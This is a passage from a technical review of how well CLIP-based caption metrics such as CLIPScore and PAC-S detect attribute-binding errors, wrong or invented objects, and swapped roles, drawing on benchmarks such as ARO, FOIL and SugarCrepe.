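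These experiments concern models that had already finished training. Yuksekgonul and colleagues offer it as a hypothesis that the same shortcut works during training, where the task is also retrieval. Lo (2026), in *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders*, supplies a calculation. Binding here means keeping track of which attribute goes with which object, so that "a red car and a blue dog" differs from "a blue car and a red dog". Lo takes a simplified loss with one wrong caption per example and compares any model with a word-only version of it, which gives every arrangement of the same words their average score. The model's advantage over the word-only version is at most

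$$(\pi+\pi')\log 2+e^{-(\Delta_{\min}-2R)}$$

π is the probability that the wrong caption is a deliberate swap of the true one, and π′ is the probability that a randomly drawn caption uses the same words. The last term is tiny if Δ_min, the margin by which the model separates captions with different words, is large compared with R, the spread of its scores among captions with the same words.

Ordinary web data contain no deliberately swapped captions. If one random caption in a million used the same words as the true one in a different arrangement, binding could improve the loss by at most about 0.0000007, because guessing between the two captions adds only log 2 ≈ 0.69 to the loss each time such a caption appears. CLIP's actual incentive is larger but still small. At the same rate, an image has about a 3% chance of meeting such a caption in a batch of 32,768. Lo also shows that a model with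 its bindings exactly reversed would do worse only by about π times its average margin, where π is the rate of such captions. So training barely penalizes reversed bindings. It doesn't work against binding either, and the best possible model under this loss does bind.

### ARO and training with hard negatives

Because word order matters so little in retrieval, Yuksekgonul and colleagues built a test in which it does matter. The test, called ARO (Attribution, Relation and Order), has more than 50,000 cases. Its relation and attribution parts use photographs from Visual Genome, a collection in which people have labelled objects, their attributes and their relations. Each photograph is cropped to two objects and comes with two captions.

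In the 23,937 relation cases, the foil is the correct caption with its two objects swapped, so "the horse is eating the grass" becomes "the grass is eating the horse". In the 28,748 attribution cases, the foil swaps the objects' attributes, so a crouched cat beside an open door becomes an open cat beside a crouched door. The order part compares a caption from COCO or Flickr30k with four scrambled versions of itself.

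They also tried to fix the problem by fine-tuning CLIP on COCO, and called the result NegCLIP. For every training caption, they generated a false one by swapping nouns, adjectives, adverbs or phrases, and they added images that CLIP rated as very similar to those already in the batch. They trained the model to match each image to its true caption rather than to these false captions, known as hard negatives, or to the captions of other images.

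| Part of ARO | Guessing | CLIP | NegCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation | 50% | 63% | 81% |
| Attribution | 50% | 62% | 71% |
| COCO order | 20% | 46% | 86% |
| Flickr30k order | 20% | 59% | 91% |

In a breakdown of the relation part, CLIP scored 59%, a version fine-tuned on COCO without hard negatives scored 64%, and NegCLIP scored 80%, so fine-tuning on COCO alone doesn't explain the improvement. NegCLIP also roughly matched CLIP on ordinary classification and retrieval. These results look like good evidence that the problem was the choice of wrong captions used in training.

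However, a reader can reject "the grass is eating the horse" without seeing the photograph. Lo points out that the scrambled captions in the order part of ARO are ungrammatical, so they can be detected from the text alone. Anudeep and Poddar cite one study that found statistical patterns that give away ARO's foils, and another in which simple rules that ignore the image did about as well as CLIP on most tests of this kind. A later benchmark, SugarCrepe, is designed to remove such clues.

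The objection does more damage to NegCLIP's success than to CLIP's failure. A model that gets 62% on a test that is partly solvable without looking is hardly showing hidden competence. But a model that improves on such a test may have learned which sentences are plausible, and the results for single relations suggest that NegCLIP did a lot of this:

| Relation | Cases | CLIP | NegCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
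| wearing | 949 | 47% | 99% |
| on | 1,684 | 52% | 86% |
| in front of | 588 | 54% | 75% |
| behind | 574 | 56% | 29% |
| to the left of | 7,741 | 49% | 50% |
| to the right of | 7,741 | 49% | 50% |

A shirt can't wear a man, so a model can choose the correct "wearing" caption from the text alone. Either of two objects can be to the left of the other, so that relation requires the picture, and NegCLIP's accuracy on it was still around chance. Its accuracy changed in opposite directions for "in front of" and "behind", which could also happen if it gave higher scores to captions with certain subjects, such as people.

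Left and right make up almost two thirds of the relation cases. NegCLIP got 50% of those right, so it could have got at most 68% of all cases right. Its 81% must therefore be an average over kinds of relation, where "eating", with only 21 cases, counts as much as "to the left of".

### How close the captions are

Lo measured the distance between embeddings of captions that differ only in which colour goes with which object, using 675 combinations of two objects and two colours. For ViT-B/32, the CLIP model that Hessel and colleagues chose for CLIPScore, the average distance was 0.237, or a cosine of about 0.97. Across 18 models, the distances ranged from 0.195 to 0.321, or cosines of roughly 0.98 to 0.95. The 0.98 in the umbrella example is therefore realistic, though Lo swapped colours rather than participants in an event.

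Paraphrases should have similar embeddings. "A blue dog and a red car" means the same as "a red car and a blue dog", but "a blue car and a red dog" uses the same words to describe something different. An encoder that ignores word order gives all three the same vector. To group only the two paraphrases, an encoder has to capture which adjective belongs to which noun.

Lo's measurements suggest that CLIP has plenty of room to place the two paired captions further apart. As a neutral comparison, Lo used a caption that lists the objects and colours without pairing them. The paired captions had a similarity of 0.97 to each other and about 0.89 to the list. The distance between them could have been as large as 0.936 without either moving further from the list, but it was only a quarter of that. Across all 18 models, the proportion was between 25% and 35%.

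Over 14 models and 66,598 decisions on SugarCrepe, Lo found that accuracy on a type of foil closely followed the average distance between the true and false captions of that type (r = 0.99). This correlation probably reflects a common cause rather than closeness causing the errors, because the sign of v·(c₁ − c₂) doesn't depend on the length of c₁ − c₂. Where training did little to reward telling captions apart, it left them close together and also left the image vector poorly aligned with their difference.

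A comparison between models supports this reading. SigLIP, a dual encoder trained with a different contrastive loss, keeps the captions in Lo's colour swaps further apart than CLIP does, but it ranks captions less accurately on ARO's attribution cases. SigLIP separates the colour swaps by 0.303 in its base size and 0.321 in its large size, and NegCLIP separates them by a similar 0.320. On the attribution cases, *Is CLIP ideal?* (Kang, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports 48.4% for SigLIP, 61.3% for the original CLIP and 72.4% for NegCLIP.

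### Which way the image vector points

*CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) uses computer-generated scenes in which any object can have any colour or texture, so the correct caption can't be identified from the text alone. CLIP's accuracy in choosing between a correct caption and one with the attributes swapped was 56% on CLEVR, a dataset of simple shapes, and 50% on PUG:SPARE, which shows animals. These results would be expected if the image vector had no reliable component along the difference between the two caption vectors.

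This could happen either because the image vector contains no information about which colour goes with which object, or because it contains that information in directions that the caption vectors don't share.

Koishigarina and colleagues trained linear probes on each encoder separately. A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of a vector's entries. Each probe had to name the colour of one particular object, such as the cube, and was tested on object-attribute pairings that the probes had not been trained on. On CLEVR, the probes were right 96% of the time from image vectors and 100% from caption vectors. On PUG:SPARE, the figures were 95% and 100%.

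Koishigarina and colleagues compare these results with random guessing among eight colours, which gives 12%. A fairer baseline is 50%, because a probe could get the cube's colour right half the time by detecting the two colours in the scene and picking one at random. They also trained encoders only to detect which attributes were present, and probes on those encoders scored 66% for images and 85% for captions. The 85% shows that a probe can recover which colour belongs to which object even from a text encoder whose training did not require that information. CLIP's scores are clearly higher, though, and its image result is especially hard to explain without some binding information.

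Both encoders contain the information, then, but in different directions. Koishigarina and colleagues compared the weights of the image probes with those of the text probes and found cosines between 0.09 and 0.20. They then developed LABCLIP, which leaves CLIP unchanged and trains a single matrix A that is applied to the caption's vector before the comparison. In the notation above, the gap becomes v·A(c₁ − c₂), so the matrix can turn the difference towards the directions used in the image vector.

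| Test | CLIP | LABCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | 58% | 95% |
| PUG:SPARE | 50% | 94% |
| ARO, relation | 63% | 82% |
| ARO, attribution | 63% | 69% |
| SugarCrepe, swaps | 62% | 74% |

For ARO and SugarCrepe, these figures come from a matrix trained on COCO with shuffled captions as negatives. The large gains on the generated scenes can't come from plausible wording, since a red cube is as likely as a blue one. The gains on photographs are smaller, and some of them might come from plausible wording. CLIP's image vectors have a good deal in common, and a matrix could use this to raise the scores of plausible captions for every image. LABCLIP also does slightly worse than CLIP at classifying pictures of single objects.

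PAC-S training adjusts CLIP's final projections, including the text projection, which is a matrix in the same position as the one LABCLIP adds. The retrained text projection could therefore do what LABCLIP's matrix does. But PAC-S trains without hard negatives, so its training, like CLIP's, does little to push the projection toward that solution.

Image embeddings also get worse as scenes contain more objects. Probe accuracy for CLEVR images fell from about 90% with two objects to about 60% with many, while for text it stayed above 80%. A linear map can't restore information that is missing from the image embedding.

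### Whether a dual encoder can bind at all

An early suspicion was that CLIP's vectors do not record at all which attributes belong to which object. OpenAI's image generator unCLIP builds pictures from CLIP image vectors, and its reconstructions often gave one object the colour of another. *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (2022), the paper that introduced unCLIP, explained this by saying that the embedding "does not explicitly bind attributes to objects".

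Kang and colleagues proved that no assignment of unit vectors to images and captions can be used both to recognize objects and to bind attributes to them, however the encoders are trained.

The vector of an image with two objects should be close to the vectors of those objects and far from those of all other objects. Kang and colleagues write this as a maximization problem and assume that the vectors of all the objects roughly cancel out when added up. The unique solution for the image's vector is then the sum of the two objects' vectors, scaled to length 1.

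The second step concerns attributes. A picture of a red car should be close to other pictures of cars and also to the word "red". They therefore write its vector as (1 − δ)·car + p·red, with δ small, and use the same p for a red ball. Adding a red car to a black ball then gives

$$(1-\delta)(\text{car}+\text{ball})+p\,\text{red}+q\,\text{black}$$

which is also what one gets from a black car and a red ball. The two scenes have the same vector, and no caption can tell them apart. Kang and colleagues conclude that retraining, fine-tuning or re-projecting CLIP can't solve the problem, and they propose a small network that reads the similarities between all tokens and all image patches instead.

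The proof's algebra is correct, but at least one of its assumptions must fail for CLIP, because LABCLIP is a re-projection and it raised accuracy from 50% to 94% on one of the generated datasets. Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, help to identify which assumption fails. They estimated a vector for each object and checked how well sums of these vectors reproduced CLIP's vectors for two-object scenes. After allowing for the objects' positions, the sums accounted for 92% of the variance for captions and between 77% and 84% for images, depending on the dataset. For an untrained network, the figures were 69% for captions and 53% for one of the image sets. The first step of the proof is therefore roughly true of CLIP.

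"Red" changes CLIP's vectors differently for different objects. Uselis and colleagues found that a simple network couldn't predict CLIP's object vectors from the objects' colours and shapes, because the relation varied from one combination to the next. They think this is why the two encoders' vectors fail to match, since each encoder can learn a different vector for a red car. This is compatible with the success of the linear probes, because reading the colour off a vector is easier than predicting the whole vector from the colour and shape.

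Kang and colleagues considered departures from their formula by adding random noise to the vectors, and found that the two scenes still had a cosine close to 1. But a trained encoder wouldn't add random noise. It could change the vector in a consistent way that depends on the colour and the object together. A cosine slightly below 1 also leaves a small margin, which can still have the right sign.

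Multiplication is one way to produce such a dependence. Lo describes a code that gives each object and each colour a list of plus and minus ones, multiplies the two lists entry by entry to represent a coloured object, and adds up the results. A version with four entries is enough to show the effect. Let car be (1, 1, 1, 1), dog (1, 1, −1, −1), blue (1, 1, 1, 1) and red (1, −1, 1, −1). (Car and blue can share a list because the code only ever multiplies objects by colours.)

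| Scene | Objects after multiplying | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Red car, blue dog | (1, −1, 1, −1) and (1, 1, −1, −1) | (2, 0, 0, −2) |
| Blue car, red dog | (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, −1, 1) | (2, 0, 0, 2) |

The two sums are at right angles, so a dual encoder that used this code for images and captions would separate the scenes by a wide margin. Adding the colours instead of multiplying would give both scenes the same vector. Both methods sum the objects to form the scene, so the difference comes from how they build each object. One weakness of multiplying is that the vector for a red car no longer resembles the one for a car, but Lo fixes this by adding the object's own list to the product.

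Lo also proves more generally that, with 512 dimensions and scenes of up to 256 objects, vectors can be assigned so that every present object ranks above every absent one and every scene's own caption ranks above all others. Lo's requirements aren't identical to Kang and colleagues', but they include both recognition and binding. The proof shows only that such vectors exist, and training might never find them. Uselis and colleagues show that training can achieve binding in a simple case. They trained small transformer dual encoders from scratch on artificial scenes, and once the training data covered enough combinations of colours and shapes, the models also bound them correctly in combinations absent from that data. The successful models had learned to combine concepts by multiplication.

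Lo proves that if a text encoder ignores word order, captions with the same words in a different order get identical scores for every image, however many dimensions the encoder has and however it is trained. When codes build nested phrases by multiplying and adding at every level, each added level shrinks the margin by a constant factor. In Lo's simulations with two parts per level and 512 dimensions, these codes could resolve only two levels, although a different kind of encoder might escape this limit.

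CLIP's text encoder is a transformer and responds to word order, as the distance of 0.237 between colour-swapped captions shows. It is therefore too strong to say that CLIPScore cannot distinguish arrangements. Its trouble with them is learned, and the architecture alone doesn't force it. With CLIP's released weights, a swapped caption usually gets a slightly different score from the true one, but the swapped caption often scores higher.

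## Wrong and invented objects

CLIP-based metrics detect most noun replacements, which change the list of things a caption names, unlike swaps of two nouns. On FOIL, the best-known test of this kind, CLIPScore ranks the true caption above the false one for 87.2% of images. On a later test, whose captions also differ in a single detail, it does so in only 54% of cases. Most of the gap seems to come from differences in which details are wrong and whether the wrong word fits something else in the picture.

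### One changed noun

Shekhar, Pezzelle and colleagues (2017), in *FOIL it! Find One mismatch between Image and Language caption*, made false captions by replacing one noun in captions from COCO with a noun from the same group. COCO sorts its 91 object categories into 11 groups, such as animals and vehicles. The researchers took the 73 categories they could use as single words and paired words within each group, such as "bicycle" with "motorcycle" and "bird" with "dog", to choose the replacements.

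To keep the foils fair, Shekhar and colleagues replaced a word only if it occurred in more than one of the image's captions, so that it named something prominent. The replacement could not be an object that COCO's annotators had labelled in the image. They kept the remaining candidates that Neuraltalk, an early captioning model, rated most likely. This gave them 297,268 pairs of true and false captions. When they showed people one caption at a time and asked whether it was correct, the majority of three raters was right 92.89% of the time.

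Hessel and colleagues used FOIL to test metrics by sampling one true caption and one foil for each of about 32,000 images. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the true caption gets the higher score, so guessing gives 50%.

| Metric | With one reference | With four references |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 66.5% | 82.6% |
| SPICE | 75.5% | 86.1% |
| CIDEr | 82.5% | 90.6% |
| BERTScore | 88.6% | 92.1% |
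| CLIPScore (uses no references) | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| RefCLIPScore | 91.0% | 92.6% |

The way FOIL was built helps the reference-based metrics in the last column. Shekhar and colleagues replaced only words that also occur in at least one of the image's other captions. There are usually four of these captions, so four references nearly always include the original word. CLIPScore compares the caption only with the image, and still beats most of these metrics when they have one reference. Choosing captions by length gets 50.2%, which is close to chance.

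This is strong evidence that CLIPScore responds to wrong objects, but a changed noun is also the easiest error for it to detect. CLIP's training batches contain many captions about dogs and many about birds, so training directly rewards telling the two apart. Even a model that ignored word order could rank "a bird on a bench" and "a dog on a bench" correctly. CLIPScore still gets about 4,100 of the 32,000 images wrong, or about one in eight.

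Sarto and colleagues report 90.2% for PAC-S++ on FOIL, three points above CLIPScore. They tested PAC-S++ on 8,000 images that were not in its training data. But their CLIPScore and RefCLIPScore figures match those of Hessel and colleagues to the decimal, while their BLEU-4 and CIDEr figures do not. If they took the CLIPScore figures from the earlier paper, the PAC-S++ and CLIPScore results come from different sets of images. PAC-S++ also has an advantage on FOIL because it was fine-tuned on COCO captions, and FOIL's captions are COCO captions with one word changed.

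One result contradicts this. On the FOIL-based part of VALSE, a collection of tests for vision-and-language models, Gomes and colleagues report 89.0% for CLIPScore but only 73.8% for PAC-S++. They also report 95.3% for PAC-S++ on replaced objects in another test in the same paper. The two PAC-S++ figures are hard to reconcile, and the lower one may be a mistake.

### The same test for video

Shi and colleagues made a video version, ActivityNet-FOIL. Their source has two paragraphs for each video, each with about three time-stamped sentences. They paired visual concepts of the same kind, such as river and pool or shirt and shoe, and replaced at least one concept in a paragraph with a partner. Where several replacements were possible, they chose the sentence with the lowest perplexity, meaning the one a language model predicts best. This produced 1,900 pairs of true and false paragraphs. They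 kept each video's second paragraph as a reference for the metrics that need one.

| Metric | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|
| CIDEr (one reference) | 77.89% |
| BERTScore (one reference) | 86.68% |
| EMScore, coarse part only | 87.95% |
| EMScore, fine part only | 90.32% |
| EMScore, both parts | 89.47% |
| PAC-S++ | 91.0% |

The fine part of EMScore gets about 45 more pairs right than the coarse part, and averaging the two loses some of that gain. Shi and colleagues attribute the difference to how much the scene changes within these videos, which makes it useful to match words with single frames. The type of error probably matters too, because a changed noun has its own term in the fine part's precision, often with a high idf weight, but is only one influence on the sentence's vector in the coarse part.

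The test is easier than its use of paragraphs suggests. Shi and colleagues cut each video at the time stamps, score every sentence against its own segment, and average the results. Sentences that are the same in both paragraphs add equally to both averages, so they don't affect which paragraph scores higher. If one sentence in three is false and scores 0.03 less than the true version, the paragraph scores differ by 0.01. The 90% therefore shows that EMScore can compare a short sentence with a short clip, but not that it can detect one wrong object in a long description.

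### Replacing an object or adding one

A wrong object replaces a correct one in the caption, while an invented object is added without replacing anything. To see how this affects the score, suppose that a caption's vector is the sum of one vector for each thing it names, with the sum scaled to length 1. Suppose also that these vectors are at right angles to each other, and that the image's vector is the same kind of sum over the things in the picture. This model is crude, but Uselis and colleagues found that sums of object vectors reproduce most of the variation in CLIP's embeddings of two-object scenes.

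If the picture contains n things and the caption names all of them, the cosine is 1. Replacing one of them leaves n − 1 things in common, and adding one leaves all n in common but makes the caption's sum longer before scaling:

$$\text{one replaced: }\frac{n-1}{n},\qquad \text{one added: }\frac{n}{\sqrt{n(n+1)}}=\sqrt{\frac{n}{n+1}}$$

| Things in the picture | Cosine with one replaced | Cosine with one added |
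|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.667 | 0.866 |
| 10 | 0.900 | 0.953 |
| 20 | 0.950 | 0.976 |

In the example with the woman, the boy and the umbrella, replacing the umbrella with a guitar lowers the score by 0.333, while adding a dog lowers it by only 0.134. A true caption that names only the woman and the boy scores 0.816, lower than the caption with the invented dog. The full true caption always scores highest in the model, but real embeddings deviate from the model, and a deviation of a given size is more likely to reverse a small gap than a large one. Invented objects should therefore be harder to catch than wrong ones.

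Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) test wrong and invented objects separately in *SugarCrepe*. They had ChatGPT rewrite COCO captions, then checked by hand that each new caption was false of its image. In 1,652 of these false captions, an object is replaced. For example, two adult bears play fighting in the water become a flock of ducks. Another 2,062 keep the original content and add an object, such as a robot toy next to a teddy bear and a stuffed fish.

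They also wanted to stop a model from finding the true caption by reading the text alone, so they scored every caption with two text-only models, one for plausibility and one for grammar, and kept a subset in which the foil scores higher as often as the true caption does. They did not balance caption length in this way. Anudeep and Poddar tested how often a rule that always picks the shorter caption is right, using 1,000 pairs of each type. The other figures in this table come from Gomes and colleagues.

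| Method | Replaced object | Added object |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore (ViT-B) | 93.6% | 87.3% |
| CLIPScore (ViT-L, a larger model) | 96.2% | 91.4% |
| PAC-S (ViT-B) | 93.5% | 88.3% |
| PAC-S++ (ViT-B) | 95.3% | 90.6% |
| Picking the shorter caption | 55.0% | 98.8% |

All four metrics do worse on added objects, as the model predicts. The result for replaced objects is solid, because 775 of the 1,000 pairs that Anudeep and Poddar checked are equal in length and the shortcut hardly helps. CLIPScore may do better here than on FOIL because the replacements are less alike. FOIL takes both words from the same group, while the prompt for ChatGPT asked for a scene "as different as possible" from the original. (The examples in the prompt were more modest, such as "wall" to "bench".)

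The result for added objects is much harder to interpret because the false caption is also the longer one. A metric that simply gave lower scores to longer sentences, without using the picture, would beat every metric in the table, including CLIPScore at 87.3%. That doesn't mean CLIPScore uses this shortcut. The same test works against metrics that reward detail. SPECS, a variant of CLIPScore for long captions that is meant to reward specific descriptions, gets 79.7% on replaced objects but 38.4% on added ones, so it usually gives the higher score to the longer, false caption. A fairer test would add a real object to one caption and an invented one to the other, so that both grow by about the same amount.

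SugarCrepe also tests errors in other parts of a caption, where accuracy is lower than for objects. With the smaller model, CLIPScore gets 82.6% when the foil replaces an attribute, such as a colour, 69.1% when it replaces a relation, and 61.2%, the lowest result, when two objects swap places.

### Captions made from questions and answers

Ahmadi and Agrawal (2023) reached a far more pessimistic result in *An Examination of the Robustness of Reference-Free Image Captioning Evaluation Metrics*. They objected that tests such as FOIL alter human captions by rule, which can produce sentences that are easy to recognize as wrong. They wanted to test with the kind of errors models make when describing pictures.

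They started with VQAv2, a dataset of questions about photographs with human answers. They fine-tuned a model called ALBEF to answer the questions and collected its wrong answers, those that matched none of the human ones. A language model, GPT-J, then turned each question and answer into a statement. For example, a question about the colour of the grass and the answer "brown" become "The color of the grass is brown." They paired each false caption with a true one made from the same question and the correct answer. Leaving out yes-or-no questions gave 38,383 pairs.

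| Judge | Fails to put the true caption first |
|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 46.34% |
| PAC-S | 46.84% |
| UMIC | 45.99% |
| People (majority of five, 2,000 pairs) | 15.4% |

CLIPScore's success rate of 53.66% over this many pairs is too far above 50% to be luck, but the score is useless for judging a single caption. PAC-S's extra training makes no difference, and UMIC does no better, although it was trained to tell true captions from false ones.

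Ahmadi and Agrawal checked 100 of the "wrong" answers by hand and found that 10 were in fact right. This explains very little of CLIPScore's failure rate. If CLIPScore did no better than a coin toss on a tenth of the pairs, it would still fail on about 45.9% of the rest. The task is also harder for people than FOIL, where they were wrong about 7% of the time on single captions, but they still do much better than chance.

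A better explanation is that most of these errors aren't about objects. FOIL only ever changes the name of an object, while VQAv2 also asks about colours, numbers, times and brands. Ahmadi and Agrawal give average scores by type of question, after rescaling each metric to run from 0 to 1 within each experiment. A selection of the CLIPScore averages shows how much the type matters:

| Question begins | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
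|---|---|---|
| What sport | 0.584 | 0.480 |
| What animal | 0.544 | 0.436 |
| What color | 0.466 | 0.454 |
| How many | 0.468 | 0.475 |
| What time | 0.405 | 0.469 |

These averages come from a preliminary experiment in which the correct and wrong answers belong to different questions, so differences between the pictures may explain some of the gaps. But the pattern fits the other tests well. Compared with correct captions, the average is clearly lower for captions that name the wrong animal, as the FOIL results would suggest, and slightly higher for captions that give the wrong number.

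Wrong words also tend to match something in the picture. Ahmadi and Agrawal describe a photograph of a red car and a person in yellow pants, where the model might answer "red" when asked the color of the pants. CLIP may score "red" highly because the car is red, and rejecting the caption would require linking the color to the right object. FOIL excludes the equivalent case for objects by requiring that the replacement object not be among those labelled in the image.

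Finally, the pairs include only questions that ALBEF got wrong, which was about a quarter of the answers that Ahmadi and Agrawal could classify. Pictures that were hard for one vision-and-language model may well be hard for CLIP too. This selection is realistic for evaluating captioners, because a captioner's errors are also cases that a model got wrong. FOIL is the better measure of whether CLIPScore can recognize common objects, but its 87.2% probably overstates how many of a good captioner's mistakes CLIPScore would catch.

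### Naming what is there

In another experiment, Ahmadi and Agrawal took 23,841 true captions about colours, times, numbers and brands and gave each three false endings: a sensible but wrong answer, the name of an object in the picture, and a random answer. The table shows one set, about brown grass, next to the averages for all sets.

| Ending of the caption | CLIPScore, grass | PAC-S, grass | CLIPScore, average | PAC-S, average |
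|---|---|---|---|---|
| True ("brown") | 0.405 | 0.532 | 0.501 | 0.576 |
| Sensible but wrong ("green, white") | 0.440 | 0.512 | 0.474 | 0.527 |
| Object in the picture ("giraffe") | 0.736 | 0.620 | 0.526 | 0.601 |
| Random ("grill") | 0.367 | 0.540 | 0.458 | 0.522 |

CLIPScore gives "The color of the grass is giraffe" by far the highest score of the four captions, and PAC-S also scores it highest. On average, both metrics score captions with misplaced objects above the true ones. Ahmadi and Agrawal call the sensible wrong answers visual grounding errors and the misplaced objects implausibility errors, and conclude that the metrics are less sensitive to implausibility. But the random endings are mostly implausible too, and they get the lowest average scores. The difference between "giraffe" and a random ending such as "grill" is that the picture contains a giraffe. UMIC scores the true captions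 highest on average, at 0.487 against 0.354 for those with misplaced objects.

The score also rises with the number of real objects a caption names. Ahmadi and Agrawal used a template to write captions such as "There is a person and a sports ball", naming one, two or three objects from each of 19,412 images. The average CLIPScore rose from 0.449 to 0.512 to 0.561, and the average PAC-S rose from 0.500 to 0.540 to 0.578. This is reasonable when all the captions are true, since the longer ones say more. It becomes a problem when a caption mixes true and false details, because naming another real object can make up for an invented one. This is why, in the simple model above, the full caption with a dog added scored higher than the shorter true caption.

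CLIPScore and PAC-S tend to give higher scores to captions that name large objects than to captions that name small ones. In 24,610 images, captions that named a large object averaged 0.434 with CLIPScore, and those that named a small one averaged 0.396. The PAC-S averages were 0.580 and 0.492. For one picture, "There is a pizza" gets 0.632 and "There is a knife" gets 0.460, although both are true. If naming the knife correctly adds little to the score, calling it a fork probably lowers it only slightly. Ahmadi and Agrawal point out that they did not control for how noticeable the objects were, so size may not be the only cause.

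Negating a caption has little effect on its score. "There is no dog" still contains the word "dog", so a metric that mainly detects which things a caption names will score it much like "there is a dog". Ahmadi and Agrawal made 80,530 captions from yes-or-no questions and negated each one. CLIPScore rated the false version higher in 41.36% of cases, and PAC-S did so in 41.83%. A captioner that correctly says a table has no plates could therefore score lower than one that invents them.

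Shuffling the words of 214,354 true captions gave a similar result. CLIPScore failed to score the original above the shuffled version in 34.32% of cases, compared with 9.18% for UMIC. The paper reports 43.05% for PAC-S and calls it the success rate, but the context and the higher average score for the original captions suggest that it is a failure rate.

The number of real objects a caption names can affect its CLIPScore more than word order does. Scrambled captions that named three real objects averaged 0.540, compared with 0.512 for well-formed captions that named two.

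### One error in a long description

Recent captioners write whole paragraphs, in which one invented object may appear among twenty real ones. In the simple model, adding an invented object to a caption that names three real ones lowers the cosine by 13%, but adding one to a caption that names twenty lowers it by only 2.4%. Longer captions also give a captioner more chances to invent objects.

Gomes and colleagues tested errors in long captions with LongCapVLCP, a benchmark built partly from two collections of detailed image descriptions. For 464 of its pairs, they asked GPT-4o to change some of the nouns or adjectives in a description and keep the rest. The changes come after the point where CLIP's text encoder cuts off its input, so the test is informative only for models with a higher limit, such as LongCLIP, a version of CLIP that can replace the original in the CLIPScore formula.

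| Test | LongCLIP (ViT-B) | LongCLIP (ViT-L) |
|---|---|---|
| Short captions, replaced object | 94.5% | 96.4% |
| Short captions, replaced attribute | 85.7% | 86.9% |
| Long captions, changed nouns or adjectives | 81.7% | 86.4% |

Some of the drop from the first row to the last must come from the adjectives rather than the length of the captions, because adjectives were already harder in short captions. With the larger model, long captions are no harder than short ones with a wrong attribute. However, GPT-4o could make several changes in one description, which makes the false version easier to spot, so accuracy for a single invented object could be lower than these figures.

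These comparisons also use the metric to score both versions of the same description. When the true and false captions can come from different images, the larger LongCLIP model scores the true one higher only 59.1% of the time. A few wrong words in a long description change the score by less than it normally varies from image to image.

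## Swapped roles

The caption "A boy hands a woman an umbrella" names every person and thing correctly even if, in the clip, the woman hands the umbrella to the boy. Tests like FOIL change a noun, so they don't cover this error. On tests that do, CLIPScore ranks the true caption above the false one only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### What counts as a role swap

A role swap keeps the verb and all the participants but switches the roles of two or more participants, so the caption describes a different event. If the true caption is "A woman hands a boy an umbrella", the woman, the boy and the umbrella can fill the three roles of "hand" in six ways. Only the true caption and "A boy hands a woman an umbrella" describe something that could happen.

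The order of the nouns doesn't determine who has which role. In the clip, a woman hands a boy an umbrella, so "A boy is handed an umbrella by a woman" is true even though it mentions the boy first. "A woman is handed an umbrella by a boy" is false, although it mentions the woman first. Swapping two nouns also doesn't always make a caption false. "A woman meets a boy" and "A boy meets a woman" describe the same meeting, so anyone who builds a test by swapping nouns has to check the new captions against the pictures.

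Several other changes look similar but test different abilities:

| Change | Caption | What is different |
|---|---|---|
| None | A tall woman hands a small boy an umbrella. | |
| Role swap | A small boy hands a tall woman an umbrella. | Who gives and who receives |
| Attribute swap | A small woman hands a tall boy an umbrella. | Who is tall and who is small |
| Relation change | A tall woman throws a small boy an umbrella. | What the woman does |
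| Random shuffle | Boy a hands umbrella tall an woman small a. | The sentence has no grammar |

Changing the relation in a caption introduces a new word, which a metric might detect without any information about who did what. For example, "A woman takes an umbrella from a boy" describes the same event as the role-swapped caption, but a metric could give it a low score because "takes" matches the image poorly.

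Shuffling a caption's words makes it ungrammatical, so a model can reject it without using the picture. Hsieh and colleagues left shuffled captions out of SugarCrepe for this reason. Even so, CLIPScore and PAC-S respond weakly to shuffling. Ahmadi and Agrawal found that both metrics score a scrambled caption about a large object higher, on average, than a grammatical caption about a small one. This is a serious weakness, but it doesn't show how the metrics treat swapped roles, because a scrambled caption doesn't specify who did what.

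### Two nouns change places

SugarCrepe has 246 false captions in which two nouns from a COCO caption change places. For example, "A woman standing behind a fence looking at an elephant" becomes "An elephant standing behind a fence looking at a woman". The text-only plausibility and grammar models get 49% and 50% on these pairs, so neither kind of clue gives the answer away. People get 99%. Gomes and colleagues report these results for the metrics:

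| Metric | Smaller model (ViT-B) | Larger model (ViT-L) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 61.2% | 61.6% |
| PAC-S | 60.8% | 60.8% |
| PAC-S++ | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| CLIPScore with LongCLIP | 67.4% | 70.2% |

With the smaller model, CLIPScore is 93.6% accurate when the false caption replaces an object instead of moving it. An accuracy of 61.2% is equivalent to knowing the answer for 22% of the pairs and guessing at random on the rest. Someone using CLIPScore to choose between two drafts that differ only in swapped roles would pick the wrong one about two times in five.

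With only 246 pairs, the margin of error is about six percentage points. CLIPScore is therefore better than chance, but PAC-S++'s 5.3-point lead with the smaller model comes from 13 pairs and might not appear in a larger test.

Larger models don't solve the problem. Hsieh and colleagues tested 17 CLIP models, whose accuracy on these swaps ranged from 51% to 67%. OpenAI's smallest and largest models in the comparison, with 102 million and 623 million parameters, both scored 61.8%. The largest of the 17, with 2.5 billion parameters, scored 62.2%.

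Fine-tuning on better captions helps somewhat. Hsieh and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning on COCO raised CLIP's accuracy on object and attribute swaps together from 63% to 71%, and that adding swapped captions as hard negatives raised it to 76%. PAC-S++ also adapts CLIP's encoders to COCO captions, so a real but modest gain for it is plausible. PAC-S uses COCO too, but it adjusts only the final projections and shows no gain on object swaps.

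The same experiments show how much implausible foils can inflate a model's score. A program that swapped words by rule produced captions such as "A fence standing behind a woman looking at an elephant". CLIP scored 72% on these swaps and 63% on SugarCrepe, while the version trained on swapped captions scored 94% and 76%.

Anudeep and Poddar reach a more pessimistic conclusion. They trained a small neural network to decide from CLIP's image and caption vectors whether the two match. It scored exactly 50% on object swaps, and they conclude that the vectors do not separate swapped captions under this probe. But the probe was trained on fewer than 200 images with swapped objects. The plain cosine already ranks 61% of the pairs correctly, so the vectors must contain some usable information that the probe missed.

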